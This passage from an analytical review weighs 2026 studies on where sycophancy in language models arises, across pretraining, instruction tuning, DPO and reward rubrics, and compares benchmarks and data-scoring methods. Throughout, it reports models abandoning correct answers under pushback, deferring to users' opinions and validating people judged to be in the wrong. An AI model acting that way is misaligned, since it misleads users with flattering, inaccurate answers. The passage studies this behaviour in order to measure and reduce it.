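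Blank and colleagues conclude that developers could remove over 70 percent of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. Their experiment supports this for one kind of removal, keeping 75,000 Qwen pairs and discarding everything else. A random 70 percent cut would leave fewer than 40,000 Qwen pairs and a similar number of GPT-judged ones, a mixture they did not test. To prevent sycophancy, they suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. With either method, developers change how they generate the whole dataset instead of searching it for bad examples.

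### The same models under different tests

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about preference training. They tested three open models (OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B) after each training stage. On each of three benchmarks, every model's sycophancy score after instruction tuning was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

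For OLMo 3 7B, both teams tested the same released models, so differences between training runs can't explain the disagreement.

| Measurement on OLMo 3 7B | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to an objection that names no other answer | not measured | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Gives way to an objection that names a wrong answer | not measured | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
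| SycEval: switches to a wrong answer after a rebuttal | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT: protects the user's self-image | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The first two rows come from Blank and colleagues and the rest from Yang and colleagues. Blank and colleagues' main result uses eleven objections such as "Are you sure?". They also tried six that name a wrong answer. The instruction-tuned model already gave way to those 97.5 percent of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. Their central finding, the rise in sycophancy during DPO, disappears with these six prompts, even though they say the high starting rate doesn't affect their findings, which concern relative sycophancy. The rise also varies among the other eleven, from 0 to 49 points.

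The rebuttals in SycEval, a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, also name a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented expert or citation supporting it. Half of them come before the model has answered. DPO raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate by 6.6 points on the mathematical questions and lowered it by 4.5 on the medical ones, so the combined rate rose only slightly.

On the opinion test, a model with no tendency to agree would score 50 percent, so expressing one score as a percentage of another is misleading. As a percentage of the score after DPO, the instruction-tuned model's 79.6 is 97 percent, but the pretrained model's score is 88 percent and a neutral score is 61 percent.

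ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, and its overall score in the table is the average of four scores. One is how often the model emotionally validates people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, which DPO raised from 74.0 to 87.6. On the same posts, DPO also raised the rate of evasive advice by 18 points and lowered the rate of accepting the poster's framing by 17 points, but the overall score includes neither result. DPO changed the model's social behavior considerably, although the overall score changed by only four points.

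The choice of test also changes which stage looks most important. The final stage of reinforcement learning raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points, more than any earlier stage, but it raised how often the model gave way to a bare objection by only 1.4 points.

### Deferring to a claim and giving way in conversation

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviors. A model may defer to a claim in the prompt with the question, or it may change its answer after the user objects. They tested 13 released models from five families on multiple-choice questions.

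They also separate how far a claim moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer. A model's firmness is the lead of its own answer over the suggested one:

lead = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer).

The push is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. With a push of 2, the model switches from an answer with a lead of 1 but keeps one with a lead of 3.

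Training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. A model can therefore change its answers less often even when claims influence it just as much. This may be why OLMo 3's SycEval rate fell from 78.4 to 60.5 during instruction tuning. Counting only changed answers would make the model look less sycophantic, when it may only have become more confident.

Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt. They compared pairs of claims, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the pretrained model and the released model trained from it ranked the two claims in the same order.

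Giving way in conversation, by contrast, increased with further training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Models with further training abandoned theirs more often than their pretrained versions did, however firmly the user objected. Placing "I think the answer is X" before the question changed 12 to 52 percent of these models' correct answers, while sending it as a reply after the model had answered changed 61 to 100 percent.

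This accounts for much of the conflict. The opinion test measures deference to a claim in the prompt, Blank and colleagues measured only giving way in conversation, and SycEval mixes the two. But Yao and colleagues found that models give way to bare objections after instruction tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the instruction-tuned model gave way most often, and preference training reduced the rate, as Blank and colleagues also found. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. Some of the disagreement about stages therefore reflects real differences between training recipes.

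### What a comparison between stages can show

The difference between the models saved before and after a stage is the effect of that whole stage in one run, given the training that came before it. This comparison is enough to support a claim about the released models, such as that OLMo 3 was already deferring to users' opinions after instruction tuning. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues trained any models or removed any data. The three seeds that Yang and colleagues mention controlled the sampling of answers, not training.

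Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that pretraining and instruction tuning are primarily responsible for sycophancy. This is a claim about what would have happened with different data. Suppose that instruction tuning raises the rate of sycophancy from 50 to 80 percent, and preference training leaves it there. If preference training alone would also have raised the rate to 80 percent, removing the instruction data would not have changed the final rate. A stage-by-stage comparison would still attribute the whole increase to instruction tuning because it came first.

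To test this, developers would have to retrain with different instruction data, apply the same preference training, and average the results over several seeds. They couldn't omit instruction tuning, because a model needs some training in conversation before anyone can test how it handles a challenge. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't identify which part of a training recipe produces which behavior.

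Yang and colleagues point out that larger models wrote much of the instruction data, and that those models had already been through preference training. Instruction tuning could therefore teach a student model sycophancy that came from the larger models' preference training.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares 741 saved models and tests how well earlier versions of a released model predict which questions it yields to pressure on. It also tests predictions from siblings, which are models that other developers trained from the same pretrained base. If a sibling predicts the released model well, the shared base is probably important, but that doesn't identify any of the base's training data as the cause.

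### Resembling sycophancy and producing it

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data itself. Like Goodfire's probe, their method uses a direction in the model's activations. They computed the average difference between the activations for sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to 450 questions, then measured how far each training example lay along that direction.

By this measure, the average instruction-tuning example was about as sycophantic as the average preference example in two of the three models, and somewhat less sycophantic in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all for instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't establish causation, but they infer that exposure to sycophancy may be greatest during instruction tuning.

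For OLMo 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of math word problems. In a typical one, a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cows and decides to weigh his own herd. Neither the question nor the answer is sycophantic. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so their scores may partly reflect tone. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations raised a sycophancy score by only 0.8 points out of 100, although subtracting it lowered the score by 11.

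The same example can have different effects in different kinds of training, so counting examples doesn't solve this problem. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the same accepted answers raised sycophancy about twice as much in DPO as in ordinary fine-tuning.

The two teams' scores disagree even on the same OLMo 3 preference data. Accepted answers were slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones along Yang and colleagues' direction, but slightly less agreeable according to Blank and colleagues' grader. No one would have predicted from either small difference that DPO would raise the rate by 19 points, or that swapping the Qwen answers would almost eliminate the behavior.

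Another experiment by Blank and colleagues shows that a description of sycophancy may have little to do with the behavior. When they told the instruction-tuned model that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user, its rate of changed answers rose by only 0.8 points. When they told it that it yields to social pressure, the rate rose by 16 points.

Scores like these are useful for choosing what to test. Given Yang and colleagues' results, an obvious experiment is to retrain OLMo 3 without its highest-scoring instruction datasets, and again without an equal amount of randomly chosen data, using several seeds for each. Until someone does this, the math problems are only known to resemble sycophancy by one measure, whereas the Qwen pairs are known to produce it.

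### Human preferences, reward rubrics and user profiles

A common explanation for sycophancy is that models learn it from preference data, because people prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They distinguish warranted agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from inappropriate agreement. Not all of the other benchmarks make this distinction.

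People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but on false claims about moral or personal matters it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the common explanation. It does show that annotators don't uniformly prefer flattery, but the researchers never trained a model on these preferences, so the result describes only the data. The OLMo 3 pairs favored correcting false views and still made the model more sycophantic, so an audit that finds no bias toward sycophancy in preference data is weak evidence that training on it won't make a model more sycophantic.

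In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did train models, but they changed the reward instead of a fixed dataset. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, a language model wrote one grading rubric that rewarded the value and another that rewarded its opposite. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics, with one run per rubric. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent in the models rewarded for the values and 36.9 percent in those rewarded for their opposites. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000.

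With one run per rubric, the seed could explain the result for any single value, including the largest gap, 6.0 points for supportiveness. But it can't easily explain why the difference had the same sign for all 20 values. If each sign were a coin toss, the chance of all 20 going in the predicted direction would be about one in a million. The experiment is good evidence for an average effect across these values. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected values likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 random values gave differences in both directions.

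They produced their largest effect without training, by placing a one-paragraph description of the user before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average across 14 models. A description of a different person made little difference. OpenAI likewise reported that users' stored memories sometimes worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Someone investigating a sycophantic conversation should therefore repeat it without the user's profile before searching the training data. If the flattery disappears, the profile was necessary for it. Training still determines how strongly a profile affects a model, since the same kind of profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.
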